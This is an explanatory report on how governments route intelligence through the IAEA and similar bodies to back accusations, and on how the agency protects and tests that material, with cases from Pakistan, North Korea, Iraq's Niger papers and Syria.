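# How states pass intelligence through international agencies to support accusations, and whether an AI agency could serve the same purpose

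## Why a state gives its secrets to an international agency

Intelligence services sometimes discover that another state is hiding a programme it has promised not to run, such as a uranium enrichment plant or a store of chemical weapons. Their government can keep quiet and go on watching, publish the evidence, share it with a few allies, or pass it to an international agency, whose own staff investigate and report to the member states. If the agency takes up the case, other governments hear the charge from international inspectors as well as from a rival of the accused.

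Several governments took this last course with Iran, giving documents about alleged weapons work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from 2005 onward. Defenders of the practice say it is one of the few ways to expose a well-hidden programme without also exposing the spies and devices that found it. Critics call it laundering, because a claim that one government made for its own reasons can reappear as the judgement of a neutral body. Which description fits a given case depends largely on what the agency did between receiving the material and reporting on it.

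### The IAEA, its Secretariat and its Board

The IAEA, based in Vienna, checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, member states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept these checks, called safeguards. Each state declares its nuclear material and the sites that handle it. Inspectors visit those sites, measure the material and take samples, and analysts compare the results with the declaration. If a state's conduct looks suspicious, the agency can also ask for a special inspection.

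For a long time this system could do little about anything a state chose not to declare. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), quote an assessment of the early decades which said that inspectors saw only declared facilities, often in a "cursory" way, and had never carried out a special inspection up to 1991. At best, the agency would have learned within six months that a state had seized its own declared nuclear fuel for a bomb. Iraq was then found to have a secret weapons programme. In the early 1990s, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of Carnegie and Carson's later book, the IAEA moved from verifying what members reported about themselves to accepting members' intelligence about one another.

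Two bodies inside the agency deal with such a case. The Secretariat, made up of the Director General, inspectors and analysts, investigates and writes the reports. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, reads those reports and decides how to respond. The Board can find a state in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations and report it to the United Nations Security Council. Its members consider their alliances and trade when they vote. An accuser who wants a formal finding therefore has to convince the Secretariat's experts and then enough of the Board, many of whose members have no particular reason to trust the accuser's intelligence service.

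### The disclosure dilemma

*Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) explains why a state might not simply publish its intelligence. The book defines sensitive information as private information that, if widely released, would let others change their behaviour in ways that harm whoever released it. Releasing it can bring incrimination benefits, which are the gains a state makes when its evidence shows that a rival has broken the rules, or clears its own name. Other states may impose penalties, the violator may give way, or a third state may become more reluctant to cheat. But release can also bring adaptation costs, the harm that follows when others adjust to what they have learned. For example, a government that publishes satellite photographs of one hidden nuclear site may find that other states it is watching have moved their work underground.

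A state faces a disclosure dilemma only when it wants to reveal intelligence but would harm its future intelligence gathering by doing so. A government that learns something damaging about an ally usually has no wish to reveal it, so it stays silent. There is also no dilemma when the target already knows about the satellite overhead, or cannot afford to hide its activities underground, because publication then does little harm.

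When both are present, disclosure can do severe damage. Germany once released drone photographs relevant to war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. This alerted Serb leaders, who could then send people back to destroy the mass graves and scatter the evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government won wide support by publicising its intelligence on Soviet missiles. The following March, intelligence officials complained in an internal memorandum that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

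Carnegie and Carson, in a 2018 draft of their theory chapter, doubt that "scrubbing", or publishing a conclusion while withholding the evidence, often works. A bare conclusion gives other governments too little to check or act on. The accuser also nearly always has a stake in the outcome, so listeners who cannot see the source will reasonably suspect manipulation. Telling only trusted allies keeps the source safer but reaches too few people. They suggest that American leaders might trust a few members of the IAEA Board, such as Britain and Australia, with raw intelligence, but also need the votes of others, such as Ghana and Estonia.

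An international body can offer a way round this if it has what Carnegie and Carson call a confidentiality system, meaning rules and equipment that restrict who may see sensitive material. The body stores the evidence securely, and its experts test it against whatever else they know. The body then sends its conclusion to all members, without the details that would reveal the source. This works only if the informed state trusts the body to keep a secret and everyone else trusts its experts to judge impartially. Carnegie and Carson therefore predict that states will share more intelligence, especially about rivals, with bodies that protect it better. They took up this claim for the nuclear field in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), which includes a statistical study.

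### Pakistan in 1978

Carnegie and Carson's nuclear example of the unsolved dilemma is American conduct towards Pakistan, which had not joined the NPT. In 1978 British customs officials noticed suspicious purchases, which led to the discovery of a secret Pakistani effort to build a plant of gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can enrich uranium to the grade a bomb needs. The metallurgist Abdul Q. Khan had stolen the plans in the Netherlands. American analysts, who had expected Pakistan to pursue plutonium instead, were slow to recognise the centrifuge effort. A CIA study in April 1978 still put even a very crude Pakistani device "probably many years away", according to declassified records in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010).

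By the autumn US officials knew better, and according to Carnegie and Carson they recognised that publicity would help other states obstruct and punish the programme. They still did not go public. Records around a State Department paper of 29 November 1978 show one of their worries. The CIA feared that even a diplomatic protest could show the Pakistanis how much American intelligence knew and so compromise its sources, which is a clear example of an adaptation cost.

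The United States did share some of its concerns privately, though. On 4 November the State Department had secretly told 12 governments that it had "highly sensitive information" that Pakistan was working on the design of a nuclear explosive, and asked them to keep sensitive equipment from the country. All 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology. The National Security Archive (2011), which published the cables, counts this as the first of about 300 such approaches over three years. On 2 November the Department had also asked its diplomats in Vienna to discreetly caution the IAEA officials who oversaw safeguards at Pakistan's reactors. David Fischer, deputy to the agency's Director General, was already uneasy, partly over a denial of access to parts of one reactor, and he replied that inspectors had instructions to be particularly alert.

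The US government had told its friends and hinted to the IAEA, but both moves achieved little. A West German diplomat doubted that Pakistan had any such intentions and had full confidence in his country's export controls, although Pakistani buyers had already made significant purchases there. IAEA inspectors could monitor the reactors that Pakistan had placed under safeguards, but British officials warned at the time that the centrifuge plant would not be covered. In 1978 the IAEA also had not yet begun to routinely take in one member's intelligence about another.

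Fear for sources certainly explains some of the American reticence, but State Department officials also wanted to resume aid to Pakistan. They were anxious to keep the country stable after a Communist coup in Afghanistan and as the Shah of Iran lost his grip on power. On 24 January 1979, less than two months after the CIA's worry about sources was recorded, the American ambassador apparently confronted Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, with satellite photographs of the centrifuge plant. If so, the American government had decided that showing at least those photographs to the state it was spying on was worth the risk to their source.

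Carnegie and Carson offer a further reason for keeping quiet: news of a violation can encourage more violations. If the culprit will not back down, its neighbours may arm in self-defence, and more distant states may conclude that breaking the rule is less disgraceful than they had thought. In their model, an enforcer hides what it knows when it cannot reverse the programme and expects others to follow. They class Pakistan as a case that fits this model but is "overdetermined", meaning that there were more reasons for silence than were needed to explain it. This limits what the example can prove about agencies. A confidential channel protects a source, but it does not help a government that wants the violation itself to stay unknown, since a report from the agency would announce it. The fear for sources in 1978 was real, but even a better-equipped IAEA might have received nothing more than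 the hint it got.

### Leads and access

An international agency needs states' intelligence because it is poorly placed to find hidden sites itself. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) describes a division of labour between national intelligence agencies and international inspectors. The intelligence agencies are flexible and have the better chance of finding the first evidence of clandestine work. States regard the inspectors as legitimate, so inspectors can go on site to verify declared activities and "confirm or disprove allegations of clandestine cheating". An intelligence service may photograph a building from orbit or intercept an order for parts, but it generally has no right to enter the building and take samples.

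States rarely want to let the agency do its own spying. Carnegie and Carson explain that governments treat their advantage in intelligence as a matter of survival, dislike paying for another intelligence service, and can imagine the new service spying on them. The agency therefore has to get most of its leads from governments. Acton concedes that passing on leads carries risks for both governments and the agency and remains controversial even where treaties permit it, but he judges it critical to effective verification.

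His argument is strongest when the lead concerns a place. If intelligence officers say that a particular hall contains centrifuges, inspectors who get inside can settle the matter fairly quickly. A lead about what officials intended, or about experiments that ended years ago, gives inspectors far less to examine, and the division of labour begins to fail because they cannot check the claim.

### Protection and authority

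A government that routes its evidence through an agency hopes to protect its source and to gain the authority of a body with less at stake in the dispute. These benefits often come together, but a government may want only one of them. When the United States gave its warning in Vienna in 1978, it asked only for inspectors to be watchful, not for a report. Conversely, a government whose case rests on commercial satellite pictures has no source to protect, but may still prefer that the agency speak because others discount the government's own word.

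Carnegie and Carson's scheme does not obviously cover that second government, because in their account a state whose evidence is not sensitive publishes it directly. Their point about interested accusers still applies, though less strongly. Most people cannot interpret a satellite image, so someone has to tell them that the long building is an enrichment hall, and whether they believe it depends on who tells them.

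The two gains can also conflict. The more the agency conceals about where a claim came from, the less other states can judge the evidence for themselves and the more they have to trust the agency. Carnegie and Carson accept this, which is why they stress an agency's reputation for unbiased judgement. In the draft chapter, they add that an agency might earn this reputation by confirming information from several sources and rejecting information that turns out to be faulty. Rejections matter because other states have little reason to trust an endorsement from an agency that has never turned down a tip.

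### A working test for laundering

Some critics would apply the word "laundering" to any use of intelligence by an international body. This report uses a narrower working definition of its own, which none of the authors above proposed. An agency launders a claim when three conditions all hold: the claim began with a state, the agency ran no check that could have refuted it, and audiences take it for the agency's own finding.

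The requirement of a check that could have refuted the claim settles most cases. A check counts if a false claim would have had a real chance of failing it. Visiting the building counts, as does asking a supplier whether it shipped the parts. Asking the accusing government whether it is sure does not count, and neither does comparing two documents from that government, since a competent forger would make them agree. The condition about audiences is harder to apply because the agency only partly controls whether it is met. Its staff may carefully attribute a claim to "a member state" and still see newspapers report it as something inspectors discovered. A claim can be laundered even if it is correct and the officials who passed it on fully believed it, because the test does not depend on truth or motive.

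Suppose a government tells the Secretariat that a certain warehouse holds undeclared uranium. Inspectors request access and swab the floor, and the laboratory finds uranium particles. The claim came from a state, and everyone will treat the result as the agency's finding. But this is not laundering, however secret the tip, because the agency tested the claim and the swabs could have come back clean. The agency then reports its own measurement, and, as Carnegie and Carson observe, new information of this kind removes the need to share the original intelligence. If the host state refuses entry, the agency can report the refusal as a fact it witnessed. The claim about the uranium remains untested, and it would become laundering if the agency's report led readers to think otherwise.

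The test does not detect bias in the choice of suspects. Governments decide which tips to give, and they have little reason to inform on their friends. According to *Briefly Noted*, the United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other state does, so the agency has scrutinized states such as Iran more heavily than American allies such as Pakistan. The comparison is a little unfair, since Pakistan never joined the NPT and owes the agency much less access than Iran does. Still, even if inspectors tested every tip and reported only what they had measured themselves, one government's interests could largely determine where they went.

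## How intelligence enters an agency and how it is protected

The IAEA's Statute, in force since 1957, lets member governments decide what intelligence to share. Under Article VIII, each member should make available whatever information would, "in the judgement of the member", help the agency. A government that discovers another state's hidden plant can stay silent without breaking this rule, and the agency cannot demand to see its files.

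A separate safeguards agreement between the agency and the inspected state governs what inspectors may do with a tip. For NPT members without nuclear weapons, these agreements follow a model from the early 1970s known as INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reprints the main articles of North Korea's agreement, which follows the model closely. Article 73 allows a special inspection if the agency considers the information the state has made available inadequate for the agency to do its job. That information includes the state's own explanations and what inspectors have learned on routine visits. The two sides must then consult under Article 77. If they cannot agree, the Board can decide under Article 18 that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to act without waiting for any dispute procedure to finish.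 If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify where the nuclear material has gone, Article 19 lets it report this outside the agency.

Article 73 does not mention information from other governments. Under a narrow reading, inspectors may check the state's account only against what the state has told them and what they have measured. Under a broader reading, the agency may find the account inadequate because of a photograph from a third country. The wording fits both readings, but the difference hardly mattered before 1991 because the agency rarely used such photographs.

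### After Iraq

Inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found a large secret weapons programme. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad where the IAEA had been checking declared fuel for years. More careful accounting for that fuel would not have revealed the rest of the programme. In February 1992 the IAEA's Board reaffirmed that the agency could carry out special inspections and seek access to additional information and places, including places the state had not declared.

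Working habits took longer to change. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, describes a "slow-motion revolution" in which the agency put less weight on routine visits to declared sites and more on looking for hidden ones. To find them, it relied increasingly on information from third parties, most of it public but some of it intelligence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the file on a single state may now contain the state's own declarations, inspection results, commercial satellite images, databases on nuclear trade and trafficking, and intelligence from other states. Analysts compare the declarations with the picture they build from the other sources.

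States that accept the Model Additional Protocol of 1997 must declare much more, including research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and must open more places to inspectors. The protocol contains no special procedure for intelligence, but longer declarations give inspectors more statements to check against outside tips. It also commits the agency to a strict regime for protecting confidential information. The older agreements already contained a similar duty, written mainly to reassure inspected states that the agency would not leak their industrial secrets. The agency had to extend the same secrecy to governments that gave it intelligence about other states.

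Some member states did not understand the agency's new approach. According to Hibbs, the technical staff kept renaming it and explained it poorly, and in September 2012 member states collectively asked for an account of it. Russian diplomats had by then begun to replace the agency's phrase "information-driven" safeguards with "intelligence-driven". They feared that bad information could serve as a pretext for American interference in countries where Russia had allies. Russia wanted member states to formally approve the programme. Iran's ambassador accused the United States of using his country's case to enter the "national security domain" of developing states.

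### North Korea, 1992–93

The agency first used the new approach fully in North Korea. The country had joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement entered into force only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it submitted an initial report on its nuclear material. The report listed a nearly finished plant at Yongbyon, the Radiochemical Laboratory, for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said the plant had run once, in 1990, and had produced a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods.

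Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste. When a plant dissolves a batch of fuel, the resulting plutonium and waste should have matching isotopes, the variants of each element, because both have the same history inside the reactor. By July the agency's analysts had found that they did not match. Hans Blix, the Director General, explained the problem in a briefing to the Security Council that the IAEA (1993) published. The mismatch indicated that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown the inspectors. Blix compared the two samples to gloves from different pairs, which meant that two more gloves had to exist. The analyses also suggested that the plant had run several times rather than once. The analysts could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

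Blix said that at this point the agency "became much interested" in information from a third party about places at Yongbyon that seemed to hold nuclear waste. He did not name the third party, but North Korea later said it was the United States.

Waste was the right thing to look for because a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, by Blix's figures. In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials make brief visits to two places. They concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other was a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. Their hosts told them it had a single storey, and they saw only military equipment there. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later revealed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures from that autumn showed a second suspected waste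 store being covered with earth. Someone had removed the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. Its layout closely resembled that of a waste site the agency knew at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Analysts call the two suspected waste stores Building 500 and the Old Waste Site, according to 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023).

Blix first tried to arrange an informal visit, which he thought would be less dramatic than a special inspection. The agency had never sought a special inspection at an undeclared site. At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November, he cited an earlier invitation from North Korea's atomic energy minister and asked him to let officials return to the building and take samples. The minister neither agreed nor refused. In January 1993 senior agency officials went to Pyongyang, where the North Koreans objected that the sites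 were military and that the agency had used information from a third party to find them.

The officials replied that their doubts had begun with the agency's own samples and North Korea's statements. Given those doubts, they argued, they could not ignore what they had learned about the two sites. This was a good answer because Article 73, even on the narrow reading, allows an inspection when a state cannot explain the inspectors' measurements. A sixth inspection team then spent nearly two weeks in fruitless discussion. On 9 February Blix formally requested a special inspection, attaching a list of the inconsistencies and naming the two sites.

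The Board met from 22 to 25 February. In closed session, Secretariat experts explained the mismatch in the samples and showed members the satellite pictures. The Board then called for access, without a vote, and gave Blix a month to report. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It described the evidence as "intelligence information" that the United States had fabricated, and argued that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts" of an enemy. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

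The grounds for that finding matter for the charge of laundering. According to the formal IAEA report, North Korea had failed to cooperate and denied access to information and places, so the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The Board did not find that Building 500 contained waste. The accusation of undeclared plutonium rested on samples the agency had taken itself, which could have matched North Korea's declaration. The claim about the two sites was weaker because nobody took samples there. Agency experts interpreted the pictures and compared one site with a place they knew.

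The agency needed both the samples and the pictures. The samples showed that North Korea's account was wrong, but not where to look. Without them, the agency would have been asking to enter military buildings based only on evidence from North Korea's main enemy. The site that officials dismissed in September also helps the agency's case. Blix's account does not make clear whether the lead to that site came from the same source as the others, but if it did, inspectors had already shown that they would reject a lead from that source.

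### Forms of handing over

The pictures from Yongbyon were shared unusually widely, passing from an intelligence service to the Secretariat and then to representatives of 35 governments. Providers often allow much less sharing. Carnegie and Carson describe intelligence reaching agencies through national briefing teams that meet a few senior officials in person, packets of documents sent electronically, and standing arrangements such as a secure portal or an intelligence liaison. The way intelligence is delivered affects what the agency can check and what it can later put to the accused.

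| Form | What agency staff can check | What they can put to the accused |
|---|---|---|
| Oral briefing | Whether the story fits their own records and imagery | A question, or a request to visit a place |
| Viewing without copying | The same, plus details they can see and note down | A description, if the provider agrees |
| Redacted document | Technical content and consistency in what remains | The redacted text, if the provider agrees |
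| Full file | Language, format, calculations, file data and links to other records | Potentially everything, if the provider agrees |

An oral briefing can be enough to send inspectors to a building. But if an accusation rests on a document, inspectors who have only been briefed on it must trust the provider's account of its contents and origin.

Viewing without copying works better for photographs than for long technical papers. An imagery analyst can study a picture for an hour and ask sensible questions about it. A physicist who reads calculations once, without keeping a copy, cannot rerun them or show them to a colleague with different expertise. If new evidence turns up a year later, the agency can compare it only with its notes.

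Redaction can make intelligence harder to authenticate, because the details that identify a source are often the ones that would help to authenticate the material. Hibbs gives the example of a country that degrades its photographs of a suspicious site before passing them on, so that nobody can learn how good its cameras are. With open sources, the agency can ask the people who run a database how they got an entry, but it cannot question a foreign agent whose existence the provider will not confirm.

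An agency can test intelligence best when it has the full file, but handing over the full file is also riskiest for the provider. The agency then needs a secure place to keep it. Carnegie and Carson write that a confidentiality system usually includes grades of sensitivity, safes, secure computers, lists of staff who may see a document, and penalties for those who disclose it. Papers left behind after a briefing may go into a safe. One official they interviewed at an unnamed organisation described a separate computer system built for sensitive technical details.

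Carnegie and Carson's interviews suggest that leaks from agencies' systems for protecting intelligence are rare, partly because states usually share with a short list of vetted staff. But officials have good reason to describe their organisation as secure, and they may never learn of a theft. One interviewee admitted that member states expect a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. Carnegie and Carson argue that a leaky system can still be worth using because it keeps the material from most governments. That is true for many secrets, but it helps less if the accused state is one of the few that can break in.

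### Originator control and Rule 70

Most intelligence services share material under originator control, meaning that the provider decides who else may see or use it. An international agency's staff may therefore hold a document they believe is decisive and still be unable to show it to the Board or the accused. In the North Korean case, the provider presumably agreed to let the Board see the pictures.

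The confidentiality rule does not bind the state that provides the intelligence. In late November 2012 the Associated Press published an Iranian document with calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield. The AP said the document came from officials of a country critical of Iran's programme who wanted to strengthen the case against it. Hibbs concluded from his conversations that the IAEA had probably already seen the document and debated whether it was genuine. The Director General would neither confirm nor deny this. If Hibbs was right, the IAEA was still keeping the document confidential after someone else had decided to publish it, and could not comment on its quality without breaking its own rules.

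The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia faced the same difficulty and addressed it in its rules. The US government helped found and fund the tribunal in the mid-1990s, but according to Carnegie and Carson it refused to share evidence linking top leaders to atrocities. The chief prosecutor soon complained that indictments would be impossible without it. Rule 70 of the tribunal's procedure let a government give the prosecutor information in confidence, to be used only for finding new evidence. The prosecutor could not reveal the information or its origin without the provider's consent.

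The provider could later agree to let the prosecutor use the material in court. Even then, the judges could not order the provider to produce more material, or force its representative to answer questions he declined on grounds of confidentiality. When the retired American general Wesley Clark testified against Slobodan Milošević in December 2003, US officials sat in the courtroom and could ask for deletions from the transcript before the public saw it.

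Rule 70 resembled originator control, but it also protected the defendant. The prosecutor could not put confidential material in evidence without first disclosing it to the defendant, so a government that wanted its intelligence used at trial had to let the defendant see it. Judges could also exclude evidence if the need for a fair trial substantially outweighed its value as proof. The IAEA has no equivalent rule, so intelligence that the accused state has never seen can influence what the Secretariat writes and how Board members vote.

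The comparison has limits, since a tribunal can send a person to prison, whereas the IAEA Board can only make a finding and refer it elsewhere. An agency would also lose many leads if it had to ignore everything it could not show to the accused. The tribunal avoided this by separating leads from evidence, and an agency could do the same. Its inspectors could follow any tip, but in its reports the agency could use evidence against a state only if that state had been able to see and answer it.

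### Whether protection brings more intelligence

Carnegie and Carson (2019) test their prediction that states share more intelligence with an agency that can protect it better, using the IAEA as the case. They date the IAEA's stronger protection to reforms that became politically possible when the Cold War ended. Using new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and an analysis of what they call the "full universe" of nuclear proliferation cases, they report that after the reforms states shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. *Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson 2020), a chapter of their later book, presents the same results.

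They expect the second result to follow from the first. More intelligence makes the agency better at finding hidden plants, and when other governments see that cheats are more likely to be caught, fewer of them build such plants.

The finding about sharing is the easier one to believe. Sharing clearly increased between 1978, when American diplomats only hinted to IAEA officials about Pakistan, and 1993, when the whole Board looked at satellite pictures of Yongbyon. It is harder to know whether better protection caused the increase, because the evidence is a comparison of the years before and after the reforms, and much else changed around 1991. Iraq had just shown that safeguards could fail badly, which gave governments a new reason to share. The Soviet Union collapsed, so the United States no longer had to worry that a Soviet official in Vienna would pass its secrets to an enemy superpower.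 The IAEA also reasserted its right to special inspections, which made a tip more useful because inspectors might be able to follow it up. Any of these could have increased sharing even without better protection.

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge the general problem and write that their analyses control for many competing factors. But a control helps only if the factor varies separately from the reforms, and several of these factors arrived at almost the same time as the reforms. Causation may also have run the other way, with governments that had already decided to share more intelligence pressing the agency to improve its security first.

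Secret sharing is hard to measure because researchers can count only the disclosures that leave a trace. Carnegie and Carson's replication data contain source files from the CIA's public reading room, the US National Archives, the National Security Archive, the Wilson Center and the IAEA. Most of these are collections of American records, so they can show a good deal about what Washington told the agency but much less about what Moscow, Beijing or Jerusalem told it. An increase in recorded sharing after 1991 might also partly reflect greater openness about it, because governments had little reason to advertise the practice while it was still taboo.

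The result for facilities needs even more care, because the number of suspected facilities depends partly on what others suspect. If more intelligence reaches the agency, that number might well rise at first, so a fall is striking and fits the idea of deterrence. But a fall also fits better hiding, which Carnegie and Carson themselves warn about, and more ordinary political change. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all turned away from nuclear weapons or suspect programmes around 1990, for reasons that had much to do with changes of government and security at home. The description of the outcome has also changed. A 2017 version of the paper reported fewer "nuclear-related transgressions", which is a claim about conduct, whereas the published article refers to suspected facilities, which is partly a claim about what others knew.

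The study makes it likely that protection helps to bring in intelligence and leaves open how much it reduces cheating.

Other organisations have adopted similar protections. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Sensitive Information in Global Governance*, examined a sample of 106 international organisations and found measures to protect sensitive information "surprisingly common", though they varied in form and frequency. This counts against the view that international bodies exist mainly to make things public, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence, because many of the measures protect other information, such as a company's prices in a trade dispute. A written rule also does not show that governments trust it. Carnegie and Carson report that leaks and a crisis of legitimacy weakened the confidentiality system of a body that arbitrates disputes between foreign investors and states.

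### Letting the accused answer

Better protection of intelligence makes it easier for a state to accuse another, but can make it harder for the accused state to reply. The details that would let it rebut a charge, such as the date of a photograph or the name on a memorandum, would often reveal the source. A guilty state could use them to find the spy, but an innocent one needs them to show that the evidence is wrong.

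Whether an accused state needs to see the evidence depends on the charge. North Korea could have answered the claim about Building 500 without seeing the satellite pictures, by opening the lower storey and letting inspectors take samples. Blix had told the North Koreans which places he wanted to see and given them the list of inconsistencies, and he offered arrangements to limit what inspectors would learn about military equipment. But a state accused on the basis of a forged letter may have no site that inspectors could check. Its best defence is to point out that the letterhead is wrong or that the supposed author was abroad at the time, and it can do so only if it sees the letter.

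The Additional Protocol gives an accused state some help. The agency must give the state an opportunity to clarify an inconsistency in its declaration before drawing a conclusion about it, and must give written reasons when it asks for access. But the agency can meet both duties by describing the problem in general terms, without producing the document that raised it. Jenkins's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* reports that Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who both worked in the Secretariat in the years after 2003, regard the lack of a transparent process in this area as a structural weakness of the IAEA.

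North Korea's objection to "espionage" was self-serving, but it raised a real concern. If any tip from a rival obliged a state to open a military base, the rival could use repeated tips to expose the state's defences one base at a time. The agency's reply in 1993 suggests a reasonable limit. Inspectors may use a tip to decide where to look, provided their own findings give them a reason to look. The drawback is that if a state's declared material is in perfect order, inspectors would have no discrepancy of their own to justify looking for a separate secret plant. Iraq in 1991 was close to such a case.

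Courts have been willing to halt a trial to protect the right of the accused to answer the charges. In June 2008 judges at the International Criminal Court halted the court's first trial, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. The prosecutor had obtained more than 200 documents that might have helped the defence, many of them from the United Nations, under promises of confidentiality that kept him from showing them to Lubanga or even to the judges. The trial went ahead only after the providers agreed to let the judges examine the documents. No one at the IAEA can stop a case because material has been withheld from the accused. Board members who doubt intelligence that the accused has not seen can ask the Secretariat about it and vote against the resolution.

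## How an agency checks what a state has given it

Before the Board votes on a charge, the Secretariat can test the intelligence behind it in roughly six ways. Analysts can do the early checks at their desks in Vienna. They usually learn more from the later ones, but those require the accused state's cooperation.

If the intelligence is a document, analysts first check whether it is authentic. They compare its letterhead, signatures, dates and style with papers they know to be genuine, which must come from someone other than the supplier. One impossible signature is enough to prove the document is forged. A document that passes may still be a skilled forgery, or a real memorandum whose author exaggerated to impress a minister.

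Analysts then check whether the document is internally consistent, with the right units, sums that add up and dates in a possible order. A mistake counts against the document, but analysts can rarely tell whether a forger or an honest engineer made it, so this check alone seldom proves a supplier wrong.

Analysts can expose a false claim by checking the state's material against procurement records and open sources, including shipping papers, company accounts, scientific articles and commercial satellite images. For example, if a document records an order for steel vessels that the manufacturer never received, the state needs to explain the discrepancy. But a forger can build a false story around real purchases, so a match is most valuable as evidence when it concerns a detail the state was unlikely to know.

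The agency can also question the accused government. A bare denial is very weak evidence, because guilty and innocent governments both deny accusations. Inspectors can learn more from a detailed answer because they can check it, and if the details are accurate, the state that supplied the intelligence may turn out to be wrong.

Access to the site can prove the supplier wrong about a place, provided nobody had time to empty or refit the building first.

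Physical samples are the hardest evidence for either side to dispute. Work with uranium scatters particles that are difficult to clean away, so a laboratory may find traces even after someone has emptied the site, as happened at Turquzabad in Iran. A clean sample can prove the state that supplied the intelligence wrong, but only if the alleged work would have left traces where inspectors swabbed.

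### Three suppliers and one source

An example with made-up numbers shows why the origin of each report matters. Suppose the Secretariat starts with a 20% chance that a state is violating its agreement, which is odds of 1 to 4. A government then reports a violation, and such a report is three times as likely if the charge is true as if it is false. The odds triple to 3 to 4, a chance of about 43%. If two more governments report the same thing, each from a separate source of equal quality, the odds triple twice more to 27 to 4, a chance of about 87%.

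Now suppose that all three governments hold copies of one document. Copies of a forgery can circulate as easily as copies of a genuine document, so the second and third reports add nothing, and the chance stays at 43%.

Inspectors then take a physical sample, and the laboratory gets a result that is twenty times as likely if the charge is true as if it is false. This raises the probability that the charge is true from 43% (odds of 3 to 4) to about 94% (15 to 1), more than reports from two further independent governments would have. The sample could also have counted against the charge. If the laboratory finds such traces in 80% of true cases and 4% of false ones, which gives the same ratio of twenty, a clean result lowers the probability from 43% to about 14%, whereas another copy of the document could not lower it.

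Several states may therefore be relying on the same source, and the agency may struggle to tell when they are. Originator control can stop a government from saying where it got a document, so two governments may each present the same document, in good faith, as their own intelligence. If one of them tested the document before passing it on, its report does add some evidence, and the right figure lies between 43% and 87%.

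### The Niger papers

The IAEA dealt with such papers in early 2003, when its inspectors were looking for signs that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei's report to the Security Council on 7 March, discusses documents from "a number of States" that pointed to an agreement for Niger to sell Iraq uranium between 1999 and 2001.

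That phrase made the evidence sound broader than it was, because at least one of the supplying states was passing on another government's material. According to the CIA's *Iraq* (2003), a secret memorandum dated four days later, the United States had given the international agency the documents only in February, and had itself received them from a foreign government.

The agency asked Iraq and Niger about the reports, and both denied them. Iraq said that one of its officials had visited several African countries, including Niger, in February 1999, and that this might have led to the reports. These replies did not settle the matter, but inspectors also obtained letters from various offices of Niger's government and compared their form, format, contents and signatures with those of the alleged documents. The agency concluded that the documents were "not authentic", and outside experts agreed.

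The CIA did not dispute this. To its credit, the United States had raised concerns about the documents' veracity when it handed them over, but they still needed to be tested. The international agency settled the matter by comparing them with genuine letters, which it could do because a third country had some to show. If the only genuine letters had been in Baghdad, the agency would have had to get them from the accused government.

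ElBaradei limited his conclusion to what the test supported. He called these specific allegations unfounded and promised to follow up any new evidence that Iraq was trying to import nuclear material. Exposing a forgery removes only the support that the forgery had added, so in the example above the chance would return to 20%, not to zero. The case is a limited guide to how well the check works in general, because nobody can count the forgeries that passed.

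A second question about Iraq concerned its attempts to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres across, which might have been meant for centrifuges. Iraq said it wanted them for copying a rocket. Inspectors gathered design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and interviewed Iraqi staff. They learned that engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and that successive committees had changed those tolerances as the project stalled.

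Most of those papers came from Iraq, which had as strong an interest in the answer as any accuser, so their agreement with one another was weaker evidence than it may seem. But the agency also brought in a team of experts in centrifuge manufacturing, and it concluded that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the considerable redesign needed to use the tubes in centrifuges. That judgement did not depend on believing Iraq's account of its rocket.

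Inspectors could do all this partly because the Security Council had given them unusually wide rights in Iraq. By 7 March they had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 they had never inspected before, and had found no evidence that the weapons programme had revived.

### Dair Alzour

In Syria, the agency received the intelligence only after the building had been destroyed. Israeli aircraft bombed it in September 2007, at Dair Alzour in the east of the country, and Syria had cleared and levelled the site by the end of October. The agency later received information alleging that the building was a reactor, built with North Korean help, that was not yet running and contained no nuclear material. Inspectors arrived in June 2008, nearly ten months after the raid, a delay that *Arms Control Today* attributed to the lack of information given to the agency. In the IAEA's *Implementation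 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the agency regretted that it had not received the information in time and that force was used before it could establish the facts.

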